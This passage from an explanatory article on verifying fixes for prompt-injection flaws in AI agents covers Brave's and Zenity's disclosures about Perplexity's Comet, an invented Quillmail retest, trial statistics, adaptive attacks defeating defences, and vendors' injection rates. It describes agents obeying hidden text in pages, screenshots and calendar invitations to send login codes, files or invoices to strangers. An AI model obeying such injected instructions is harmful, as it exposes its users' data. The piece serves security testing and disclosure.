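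Perplexity's head of communications, Jesse Dwyer, gave a different account, saying "This vulnerability is fixed" and that Perplexity had "worked directly with Brave to identify and repair it" (SQ Magazine's *Comet browser security flaw exposed user data* has the full statement). A Chinese newspaper article reproduced in OECD's *Perplexity Comet AI Browser Exposes Users to Security Breach and Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) reports a spokesperson's claim that Perplexity had fixed the flaw before anyone discovered it and that no user data had leaked. Since Brave had discovered it, the spokesperson perhaps meant before any attacker did. None of these reports dates Perplexity's statements precisely, so Dwyer may have spoken before or after Brave's last test.

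Brave reported another flaw in Comet on 1 October. Users can ask Comet about a screenshot of a page, and Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that the agent would follow instructions written in faint blue on yellow, which a person would hardly notice. Brave gave notice on 2 October that it would publish the flaw, and did so on 21 October. Brave's timeline lists no reply from Perplexity, fix or retest. The same post describes a flaw in another browser, Fellou, and Willison said it was unclear whether either company had mitigated its flaw.

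The screenshot attack doesn't show that the August fix failed. Perplexity could have blocked every hidden comment in a page's text and still have overlooked text in pictures. But Brave traced both attacks to the same weakness, a failure to keep the user's words separate from untrusted content, which would make the screenshot attack a variant of the earlier one. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* goes further and treats the screenshot attack as a sign of a faulty architecture.

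On 22 October, the day after Brave's second post, Perplexity's security team wrote that malicious prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry", according to PPC Land. This is compatible with Dwyer's statement if Dwyer meant only the attack in Brave's first report. A Comet user who had read only "This vulnerability is fixed" would probably have thought the fix covered more than that attack.

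### What "not fully mitigated" could mean

Brave's first post doesn't include the number of trials for any test or specify any version of Comet, or whether the later tests used the original Reddit comment or a new one. Each omission allows a different explanation of what Brave saw after 20 August.

| Missing detail | What may have happened | What follows for "fixed" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | The original comment still worked occasionally, and the test on 13 August was too short to catch it | It was never true |
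| Build | The original comment worked again because Perplexity had since changed the browser or the model | It was true on 13 August and later became false |
| Input | The original comment failed, but a reworded one worked | It was true of the reported comment only |
| Trigger and settings | The comment failed when the user asked for a summary, but worked with another request | It was true of one way of using Comet |
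| Harm | Comet followed the hidden instructions but stopped before it had posted the login code | It was true of the theft, but not of the injection |

Brave's phrase "the kind of attack" best fits a retest with a reworded comment. If the original comment had worked again unchanged, Brave would have had good reason to say so, because that would have been a much stronger criticism. This is only a guess from the wording, and Brave should have said whether it changed the comment.

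Brave could not have supplied all of these details, because Perplexity can change the model on its servers without outsiders seeing. In October, Chaikin and Sahib wrote that they couldn't be sure how Comet read the text in a screenshot, because its code isn't public. According to the Chinese article, Perplexity also hadn't shared its fix with Brave. But Brave knew how many times it had run the attack and which text it had used.

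Outsiders can't recover the missing details later, because nobody can rerun the test on Comet as it was on 13 August. Longpre and colleagues point out that a flaw in a hosted product may no longer be reproducible once the vendor has changed something.

Journalists drew quite different conclusions from Brave's timeline:

- Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet* took 28 July, when Brave found the fix incomplete, as the date of a more complete fix, and 13 August as confirmation that the patch worked.
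- SQ Magazine wrote that Brave first reported the flaw on 11 August, that it was still open on 20 August and that Perplexity patched it afterwards. Digital Watch's *Brave uncovers vulnerability in Perplexity’s Comet that risked sensitive user data* gives the same sequence.
- The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity’s Comet browser* reports that Perplexity had issued updates, but that according to Brave the issue wasn't fully resolved.
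- Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams* describes the flaw without mentioning any fix.
- Willison wrote that the fixes "were later defeated and the vulnerability remains".

The Decoder's version is closest to what Brave wrote. Willison's is a fair reading of the update but is stronger than Brave's wording, because "defeated" implies that somebody got past a working defence. Brave may have found that the defence had never worked reliably.

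### Choosing a word for the result

Vendors naturally say "fixed," which can refer to any of the three standards of adequacy. Dwyer used the word without naming the change or saying what Comet would now refuse to do. Brave's "appears to be patched" is more cautious, but readers can't tell how thoroughly Brave retested the attack, because a finder could honestly write it after trying the attack once or 500 times.

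"Could not reproduce" is even harder to interpret. GitHub first gave this answer about the credential leak from its Copilot agent, but later paid for the report. The tester may have used a different configuration or stopped after too few attempts. Something outside the agent may also have changed. For example, Brave's attack needed Reddit to display the hidden comment and accept Comet's reply. If Reddit had blocked either, the attack would have failed even if Comet had not changed. A finder should therefore check that the agent read the hidden text before counting a trial as a failed attack.

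When an attack stops working but the vendor has announced no change, finders may infer a fix, as SquareX did in its dispute with Perplexity, which TechRadar reported. An unannounced change can be a real repair, but users who read only the vendor's notices would not learn of it.

Zenity Labs found that a calendar invitation could make Comet read files on the user's computer and send their contents to a stranger. According to its post *PerplexedBrowser*, Zenity reported the flaw on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity rated it critical and changed the browser's code to block the agent's access to local files. Zenity described the result of the fix in two ways. It wrote that it had confirmed on 13 February 2026 that the fix was effective, and also that "The attack demonstrated here no longer works."

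Perplexity needed more than one attempt to fix the flaw. VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser* reports that Zenity bypassed the first patch on 27 January and that Perplexity issued another on 11 February, two days before Zenity confirmed the fix. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, an overview of its browser research, lists two bypasses, each of which wrote the address of a local file in a form the block didn't recognise. The overview doesn't date them, and VPNCentral's timeline includes only one, so the other may well have come after Zenity had called the fix effective.

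Both phrases were reasonable in February, but the narrower one is safer. If Zenity did find the second bypass later, "effective" stopped being accurate that day, while the demonstrated attack may still fail as the company said. "Bypassed" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a finder changed a few characters or that the vendor's whole approach was wrong. Zenity argues for the second meaning in its overview, saying that Perplexity closed each disclosed route but missed the underlying behaviour.

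A vendor can also report a rate instead of calling the problem "fixed". When Anthropic released an early version of its Claude extension for the Chrome browser in August 2025, it tested 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. PPC Land reports that the attack success rate was 23.6% without the new protections and 11.2% with them. The figures omit details such as which cases still succeeded, but customers can see from them that some attacks still worked.

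### Corrections after publication

Brave put its correction next to the entry it qualified and left the 13 August result in place, so readers can see both what Brave believed when it published and what it learned afterwards. Dating the correction would have been better still, because readers could then tell whether Dwyer's statement came first.

Brave made another change to the post without marking it. In August, Willison quoted one of the post's proposed remedies, which was that a browser should separate the user's instructions from the page's contents when it sends them to the "model". The post now has "backend" instead of "model", meaning the vendor's servers. Willison had objected that no model can reliably keep the two apart. That objection largely doesn't apply to the new wording, because software on a server can track where each piece of text came from before passing it to the model.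 Someone who reads the current post and then Willison's criticism would wonder what the criticism was about.

*Perplexing* (2025), a post by the security company ActiveFence, showed that hidden prompts could make Perplexity's Comet display phishing links. ActiveFence later added an update at the top saying that Perplexity had reassessed the flaw and raised its classification, and that the two companies were working to make sure the issue was "fully resolved". The update implies that the fix wasn't finished, but readers can't tell from the post's date, 6 October, when that was the case or when Perplexity raised the classification.

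Zenity described its bypasses of the Comet patch on the overview page, but the summary of its original post still describes the fix as effective. A dated note there, with a link to the later finding, would help readers who arrive from a search engine. Such notes take a finder almost no effort, and vendors could add them to their advisories just as easily.

### The FLARE-AI form

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI for the first report of a flaw, but its fields are also a good starting point for reporting a retest. The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions come next.

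FLARE-AI requires only six items: the reporter, the system with the flaw, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Reporters can fill in up to 30 fields. The optional ones include steps to reproduce the flaw, evidence files, whether the finder has already published, "statistical validation metrics", and session identifiers, which let the vendor find the same conversation in its own logs. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read.

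The short list of required items was a compromise between finders, who told the team that long forms would put people off, and vendors, who wanted enough detail to act on. Existing forms range from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on the form for MITRE's ATLAS database of attacks on AI.

The team tested early versions of the form by asking security researchers to report real flaws they had already found. The researchers ran into problems such as ambiguous terms, no way to answer "unknown" and nowhere to explain an uploaded file, which the team corrected. The team did not measure whether vendors handle FLARE-AI reports faster or whether more people report flaws, leaving both questions to future research. The tests are decent evidence that finders can use the form, but they do not yet show that it leads to better fixes.

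FLARE-AI can pass on a status such as "remediated", but none of its listed fields is for a retest. Its sample report, which describes how researchers extracted part of an OpenAI model, also lacks useful details. The version entry is just the model's name, "GPT-3.5-Turbo", with no date or build, and the report includes no statistical metrics.

One suggestion from the consultation could get in the way of retests. Some researchers worried that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts would flood the system, and proposed software to detect similar submissions. Such a filter makes sense for first reports, but after a fix it might discard a report whose slightly different prompt shows that the fix was too narrow.

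### A model retest report

A retest report needs the date, the build, the exact configuration, the inputs (the original and any variants), the number of trials and successful attacks for each input, the evidence of harm, the vendor's statement and the remaining uncertainty. The table gives an example for an invented mail assistant, Quillmail. On 2 March 2026 a finder reported that a hidden instruction in an email made Quillmail forward the user's latest invoice to a stranger. The vendor announced a fix on 16 March.

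| Entry | Quillmail retest |
|---|---|
| Date | 18 and 19 March 2026 |
| Build | Browser extension 3.2.1; the vendor doesn't publish the model's version, so the finder attached session identifiers |
| Configuration | Paid personal account; mail and calendar connected; default permissions, which let Quillmail forward mail without asking; memory off; a new chat for every trial |
| Inputs | The email of 2 March, unchanged; five rewordings written before the retest began; the original instruction moved to a calendar invitation |
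| Trials and successes | Original email: 0 of 60 (27 of 60 before the fix). Rewordings: 4 of 150, all four from the same rewording, which had 30 trials. Calendar invitation: 11 of 60 |
| Evidence of harm | The invoice reached a second mailbox in every success; the finder owned all the accounts; in seven other trials Quillmail drafted the message without sending it, and the finder counted these as failures |
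| Vendor's statement | "We have deployed a fix for the reported email" (16 March) |
| Remaining uncertainty | The original email might still work in up to about one trial in 20; no test of the calendar invitation before the fix; no test of business accounts or the phone app |

The vendor could cite the first result and truthfully say that it had fixed the reported email, while the finder could cite the calendar result to show that the theft still works. Readers who see the whole table can tell that both are right about different inputs.

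The result from before the fix matters as much as the one after it. If the original email had succeeded only once in 60 trials on 2 March, no successes in 60 on 18 March would be very weak evidence that the vendor's fix worked. The finder has no earlier result for the calendar invitation, so they can't say whether the fix lowered that attack's success rate or had no effect on it.

Averaging the results across rewordings would be misleading. Four successes in 150 trials is under 3%, but all four came from one wording that was tried 30 times, a success rate of about 13%, and an attacker would naturally use that wording. Zenity reports that in its Comet research, its team kept rewriting the invitation on its own accounts, where it could try as often as it liked, until the attack worked reliably with many different user requests. A retest with a handful of prepared rewordings will therefore tend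 to underestimate a patient attacker. Preparing the rewordings in advance still stops the finder from trying hundreds and reporting only the one that succeeded.

The entry on harm also keeps readers from mistaking a test for an attack that harmed someone. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents uses AI to label news stories, and it labelled the harm in several articles about Brave's demonstration as "realized". Brave had shown a theft from its own account, and nothing in those articles identifies a victim. Similarly, FLARE-AI's sample report answers yes to the question about harm, although the researchers had discovered the flaw by testing. The organisations that coordinate disclosure had already complained that the form's original phrase, "real-world", was ambiguous, and the team changed the question to ask whether harm has already occurred. A finder can avoid this confusion by stating whose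 data was taken and from which account.

A finder can publish such a report without publishing the attack. The vendor needs the exact text of each input, but the public version can describe the input in general terms and give a hash of the text. If the finder releases the text later, anyone can use the hash to check that it is the text from the test.

Retesting this thoroughly takes a lot of work, and many finders are unpaid. Brave's demonstration took two and a half minutes, according to the Chinese article. At that speed, the 270 Quillmail trials would take more than 11 hours unless the finder automated them. A much shorter version would still be useful. Brave's entry for 13 August could have read "original comment, no successes in 20 trials, current Comet version", with the true numbers filled in, and that alone would have ruled out several of the interpretations above.

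### Who benefits from which result

Brave had an interest in the outcome. In its first post, it criticises Comet and also says that Leo will bring safer agentic browsing to nearly 100 million users. Willison saw some hypocrisy in this and doubted that anyone, including Brave, could build such a feature safely. The individuals involved can benefit from publicity too. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page on his own website, Sahib lists ten articles and blog posts about the research and credits it with having "shaped the conversation in 2025".

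Yet Brave also published the result of its 13 August test, which favored its competitor, Perplexity. It could have reported only that the first fix was incomplete. Its later statement that the problem persisted therefore deserves more trust than it would if Brave had published only results unfavorable to Perplexity.

Many other finders sell protection against the attacks they publish. Zenity (2026) announced its browser findings in a press release, and its overview page ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration. Tom's Hardware observed that Brave and Guardio, another company that had tested Comet, both gained more by disclosing the flaws than they would have by exploiting them. Coordinated disclosure is supposed to work that way, but it also means that such a company gains more from a failed fix than from a successful one, because a failed fix supports the argument that customers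 can't rely on the vendor.

Vendors have the opposite interest. Perplexity had advertised Comet's "enterprise-grade security", according to Tom's Hardware, and it made the browser free for everyone on 2 October, one day after Brave reported the screenshot flaw. A company in that position wants to close the report, so it is not surprising that Perplexity's head of communications said firmly that the issue was "fixed", while its security team admitted that the problem was unsolved.

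These interests probably affect what people choose to test and say more than whether they tell the truth. A finder can keep trying variants until one works and then stop, while a vendor can stop after confirming that the reported input no longer works. The model report limits both habits because the finder has to list the attempts that failed and quote the vendor's exact words beside the results.

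Before Comet's launch, Perplexity paid the security company Trail of Bits to attack it. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an attack in which a request for a summary led Comet to open Gmail and send the contents of the user's mail to an outsider. In the post, Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says the work "helped us identify and close these gaps before launch". Nobody disputed the outcome. But if "launch" means Comet's first release to subscribers, on 9 July 2025, Brave took a login code from Gmail through a page summary 16 days later. Perplexity had presumably closed only the particular gaps that Trail of Bits had shown it.

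### Why there is no failure rate for fixes

The published cases are not a reliable guide to how often fixes for agents fail, since they became public largely because something went wrong. Brave found Perplexity's first fix incomplete, Zenity got past another one twice, and Radware and Capsule found new ways to get data out of products that OpenAI and Salesforce had already repaired. A finder whose retest shows that the fix works has little to write about beyond one line in a timeline, and journalists have even less.

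This effect can be strong. In a hypothetical case, vendors fix 200 flaws and 20 of the fixes fail. If finders publish 80% of the failures and 10% of the successes, the public sees 16 failed fixes and 18 successful ones. Almost half of the published fixes failed, compared with 10% of all fixes.

Some failed fixes are also missing from the published record. Many finders never retest, some have agreed to keep quiet, and others are waiting for a second fix before they write anything. A vendor may also reword its filter without knowing that the old one had stopped working. Disputes are almost certainly over-represented among published cases, but the true failure rate isn't necessarily low. We can't tell from these cases whether it is above or below 10%.

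They also come from very few products. Brave, Guardio, LayerX, ActiveFence, SquareX, Zenity and Trail of Bits all published findings about Perplexity's new browser, Comet, which attracted much attention. Perplexity may be worse than other vendors at fixing such flaws, or finders may have tested its fixes more often.

Calculating a failure rate requires a list of fixes drawn up before the retest results are known. A vendor could compile this list from its own records, agree in advance on what counts as a failure, ask every finder to retest, and publish the totals along with the number of finders who never replied.

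## How many trials show that a behaviour is gone?

No number of trials can show that an agent will never repeat a behaviour. A clean retest can only put an upper limit on how often the behaviour still occurs. If a finder repeats an attack 20 times and it never works, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. After 300 clean trials, the limit falls to about 1%. Both figures hold only if the trials are independent, and they apply only to the attack the finder tried.

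### Why an attack works in one run and fails in the next

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each chosen token becomes part of the model's input, so a small early difference can lead to a completely different outcome. After reading the same hostile email, an agent might summarise it in nine runs and open the mail tool in the tenth.

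If an attack needs several steps, these chances multiply. An agent that complies with each of four steps 80% of the time completes the theft in 41% of runs. Conditions outside the model also vary. A page may load too slowly, or a search may return results in a different order, so an agent can behave differently between runs even if the vendor turns off random token sampling.

A tester can treat runs of an attack as draws from a bag of red and white marbles, with each marble put back after it is drawn. Red marbles stand for successful attacks, and their share of the bag, p, is the attack's true success rate. The tester has to estimate p without looking inside the bag.

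### What a clean retest rules out

Each trial fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If an attack still works in 10% of runs, 20 trials have a 12% chance of coming out clean, which is nothing remarkable. If it works in 20% of runs, the chance is about 1%. The 95% upper limit is the success rate at which a clean retest would have exactly a 5% chance:

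(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 trials, 0.05^(1/20) is 0.861, so the limit is 13.9%. For 300 trials it is 0.990, and the limit is 1.0%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. It works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Trials, all clean | 95% upper limit | 3/n |
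|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

By the same equation, a finder who wants a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) trials, where p is the probability of failure in each trial. That is 29 trials if the failure rate is 10%, 149 if it is 2%, and 299 if it is 1%. A rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials, which would take more than five days at the pace of Brave's Comet demonstration.

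The 13.9% limit means that if the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 such retests would come out clean. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the true rate is below 13.9%. Some calculators give 16.8% for the same 20 trials because they split the 5% between an upper and a lower limit, so it helps to name the method.

Testers need none of this for AgentForger and similar flaws in ordinary code, where a single click can show whether the repair worked.

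### Trials that aren't independent

The formula assumes that the 20 trials are independent and that the behaviour has the same probability of appearing in each. Several features of agents can make either assumption false without the tester noticing.

Many services cache results, saving the answer to a request and returning the saved copy when the same request comes again. If 20 runs all return copies of one answer, the finder has run only one trial, and the upper limit is 95%.

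An agent's memory can distort a retest in either direction. An agent that remembers flagging an email in the first trial may refuse to act on it in the next 19. Hidden instructions that reach the memory, as in ZombieAgent, could instead make the attack succeed in every later trial.

A vendor may also change the build partway through testing. If it replaces the model after 150 of 300 clean trials, only the last 150 apply to the model users now have, and the limit for that model is 2%.

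One retest can involve two models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes its tests of Claude Fable 5.1, reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over whenever certain safety classifiers blocked a request. This happened in roughly half of the coding runs, so 300 coding trials of Fable 5.1 might have tested each model about 150 times.

Anthropic checked whether the substitution mattered. Attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that the older model answered (0.06%) and in 4 of the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 answered (0.07%). Anthropic calls these rates comparable, but one success in 1,653 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.34%, so the older model could be several times easier to attack.

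When a person has to approve an agent's actions, that person's attention also affects an attack's success rate. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An attack is therefore more likely to succeed late in a long session than at the start, and a retest that used only short sessions would miss the difference.

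The finder in the Quillmail example avoided some of these problems by turning memory off and starting a new chat for each trial. Placing the hostile text at a new address each time also helps, as does mixing the original attack and its variants in random order. If the finder runs all the variants last and the vendor changes the build overnight, the variants may look weaker than they are.

### Small tests, and before against after

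If an attack works in 4 of 5 trials, its estimated success rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%. The lower end is the true rate that would produce four or more successes 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate that would produce four or fewer 2.5% of the time. Neither the finder nor OpenAI can use this result to show whether the attack meets the 50% threshold in OpenAI's safety bounty.

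For comparison, Anthropic's testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, which gives an interval of about 12% to 16%.

Small tests can still reveal a large change. If an attack worked in 8 of 10 trials before a fix and in 2 of 10 afterwards, one can use Fisher's exact test to ask how likely such a split would be if the fix had done nothing. There were 10 successes in 20 trials. Shuffled at random between "before" and "after", they would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 2, in either direction, about 2.3% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, p of about 0.02 is decent evidence that the attack now works less often. (The p in a test result is a different quantity from the success rate p.)

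The attack worked in 2 of 10 trials after the fix, which proves that the flaw remains. The vendor can fairly write that the change reduced the attack's success rate, though the finder would also be right to write that the attack still works. Neither knows the new rate precisely, because 2 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

A drop from 1 success in 10 trials to none in 10 is no evidence of improvement, because a single success would be equally likely to fall in either group if the fix had no effect.

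Results are also misleading if a tester repeats a test and reports only the best outcome. Suppose an attack still works 10% of the time and the vendor runs a 20-trial retest up to five times, stopping at the first clean one. The vendor then has a 48% chance of getting a "0 of 20" result it can publish. Testers can prevent this by deciding on the number of trials in advance or by publishing every trial.

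If a finder keeps trying attacks until one really works, that success shows the flaw exists, however many attempts failed first. But the finder can't claim the attack is reliable without running the successful version again and counting the new trials separately.

### From a rate to a thousand inboxes

An attack with a low success rate can still be almost certain to work on somebody. Anthropic describes an attacker who sends the same hostile email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that reads it has a 0.5% chance of obeying, the chance that at least one obeys is 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%, and the attacker can expect about five successes.

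AgentShield reports in *What bothered me about the new SafeBreach Gemini paper wasn't the exploit* that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. AgentShield develops a competing filter, so it has an interest in these figures, but Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives the same 31.5%.

Without the safeguards, the attacker would have a 99.3% chance of at least one theft after only about 13 inboxes, and a thousand inboxes would yield about 315 thefts. Preventing 310 of those 315 thefts is a great improvement for the people who own the inboxes, but it matters less to a company where access to any one of the thousand inboxes would expose all its systems.

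This calculation assumes that every email has the same 0.5% chance of working, which may be wrong, because a published rate is usually an average over many attacks. Suppose one wording in 200 always works and the other 199 never do. The average is still 0.5%, but an attacker who picks a wording at random and sends it to a thousand inboxes will get either a thousand successes or none. An attacker with their own account would test the wordings on it first and send the one that works.

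### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed test set is a list of attacks written before the test and not changed in response to the defence. Vendors need such sets because the simplest way to compare two builds is to run the same attacks on both. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, tries an attack and changes it based on the result.

More trials of a fixed attack don't reduce the uncertainty about an adaptive one, because each wording has its own success rate. If the reported email fails to trigger the behaviour in 300 trials, the finder knows that this wording rarely works, but has no direct evidence about a different wording.

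*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how large the difference can be. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team chose the kind of attack that seemed most likely to work. In some attacks, they used the model's internal calculations to adjust the wording. In others, they trained a second model by rewarding it for successful attacks, or repeatedly altered the most promising wordings. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to write attacks.

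Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them were Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of the text so that the model pays more attention to them, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a standard test set succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but the team's adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four classifiers still let the attacker through 71% of the time.

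The team also tested MELON, a defence that relies partly on attackers not knowing how it works. The search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. This matters for coordinated disclosure because the next attacker may learn what the fix does from a vendor's advisory or a finder's article.

These attackers had unusual advantages. They had large computing budgets, and when they attacked the classifiers they could see each one's confidence score that a text was hostile, which the vendor of a commercial agent would not normally show an outsider. Nasr and colleagues gave them these advantages on purpose, following the convention in security research that a defence shouldn't depend on the attacker having limited knowledge or resources. The competition also provides some evidence that attackers can succeed without these advantages. On a selected group of scenarios and defences,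 the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, who had only limited feedback, collectively broke every one.

The 90% figure is now out of date, since it describes research defences and models from 2025. The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defence is the more lasting result. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, and that a tester can at most try hard to break it and fail. They still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers.

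They also warn against relying on a model to judge whether each attack succeeded, and they checked their own successes by hand. This precaution matters in a large retest because if an automatic judge wrongly reports a success in 1% of trials, a fully repaired agent will appear to fail about three times in 300. Checking those three takes a few minutes. Missed successes are harder to find, because the tester would have to read the other 297 runs.

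### Held-out attacks and the 0.00% result

A vendor can check whether a fix works beyond the examples it has seen by having an outside tester keep some of the test attacks secret. Anthropic did this with auto mode, a setting in which Claude Code approves its own actions after a classifier has checked them. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, attacked the classifier and gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and advice on strengthening the classifier. After Anthropic made changes, Apollo retested the classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

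Anthropic reports that, after the change, the classifier caught about half of the held-out attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over the shared and held-out attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that the change did more than block Apollo's examples. The new misses are a reason to test a fix on some attacks that failed before it, since a finder who retests only the successful ones can't discover that the fix has made others work.

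Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test several agents against 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, with ten runs of each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. If all 720 were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario share the same hostile text, so it is safer to count scenarios. No successes in 72 gives a limit of about 4%, so up to one in 25 similar scenarios might still have worked.

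Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, rather than the models under test. Even without auto mode, their average success rate against the newer Claude models was only 0.09%. That left almost nothing for auto mode to stop, so the test couldn't show how much protection it adds. The test was more informative about OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, where an automatic reviewer reduced the rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer, which could change the result.

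In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in 60–80% of runs in a small test of auto mode. Anthropic had cited the 0.00% rate for this mode. It closed his report as informative because it considered auto mode a best-effort feature, not a security guarantee (*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*; The Next Web, *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*).

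The small number of runs doesn't explain the gap between the two rates. Rehberger ran each of three variants five times, and even 3 successes in 5 imply a true rate above about 15% for that variant. Both rates can be correct because his attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios. It may also belong to a different category. Willison (2026) added a correction to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* three days later, agreeing that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection.

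### Injection rates in system cards

Anthropic's system cards give injection rates for several models, including rates both with and without safeguards for some. In the table below, the two browser figures without safeguards are directly comparable because they come from the same evaluation, but the Opus 4.6 figures come from a different test.

| Model and test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
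|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 3.7% | 0% across 129 scenarios |

The Opus 4.6 figures, which VentureBeat took from a February 2026 card, show that repeated attempts can be far from independent. A single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have an 86% chance of success after ten attempts and would be nearly certain to succeed well before the 200th, but the actual figure after 200 was 78.6%. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others however often the attacker tried. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

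The Decoder reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, but up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. That is a strong result for a browser agent, though it applies to Anthropic's own software with its safeguards on. AgentShield notes that developers who use the model through Anthropic's API don't get the browser safeguards, so the figure without safeguards may be closer to what those developers' customers face.

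Rates also vary between models from the same vendor. Anthropic measured 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5 in the browser test without safeguards.

Anthropic reports results for Fable 5.1, released in September, on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from public competitions. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. The tests ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection. Most successes came when the model operated a computer through its screen, where the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant of the other companies' models, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of them were between 24% and 53%.

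These rates probably make the models look somewhat more secure than they are. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on many models, and Anthropic explains that a model usually does worse when competitors have tailored attacks to it. Anthropic therefore reports only on models that weren't targets in the competitions. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it leaves out the adaptive attackers who would matter most after a public dispute over a fix.

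The benchmark also changes. In July, attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, according to The Decoder. In September, Anthropic gave 4.8% for the same model, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and letting an older model answer some requests. Anthropic found no sign that using the older model weakened the results, so the new attacks are the likelier cause of the increase. Someone who didn't know the test had changed could conclude that Opus 5 had become less safe over the summer.

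Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 within about ten weeks. In November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the system card for Fable 5.2, which has its own section on prompt injection. A finder who reported a flaw in September and retested it in late November would probably have been testing a different model, and so could not add the earlier trials to the later ones.

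## How can a claim that the behaviour persists in other configurations be checked?

One successful attack is enough to prove that a behaviour persists in another configuration, as long as the finder recorded the configuration and the time of the attack. Proving that it doesn't persist takes far more work, because the vendor would need many trials in which the attack fails, in every configuration its customers use. A single success can still mean less than it seems to, because it may come from a different weakness, an old build, or a setup that hardly anyone uses.

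A researcher can make this claim even when the vendor's fix works. The security company Aikido reported a flaw in Gemini CLI, and Google fixed it. Aikido's researcher said the problem was "not an isolated case" because it came from the way most AI models work, according to CyberScoop. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex require write permission for the project by default, but Aikido said simple commands could override this. If only a project's own administrators can override it, Aikido's claim applies only to projects that have done so.

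### Is it the same weakness?

In August 2026, Johann Rehberger and veganmosfet each got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in auto mode with Claude Opus 5. veganmosfet's attack, described in *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (2026), steered the agent with hidden hints. Rehberger's attack contained no hostile instructions for the model, which is why Willison (2026) calls it more of a "confused environment attack".

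Whether these attacks share a weakness depends on how one describes the weakness. Both relied on auto mode letting the agent run a stranger's code, but only veganmosfet's also relied on the model following a stranger's instructions.

A practical test is whether one change would stop both attacks. The CVE rules use a similar test to decide whether two vulnerabilities are separate. A filter that looks for hidden instructions might catch veganmosfet's hints but would find nothing in Rehberger's material. Requiring the agent to run external code only in an isolated environment would limit the harm from both. A finder who claims that the behaviour persists should therefore name the change the vendor should have made, so that others can judge whether it would have covered the new case.

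### Was the build current, and do people use the setup?

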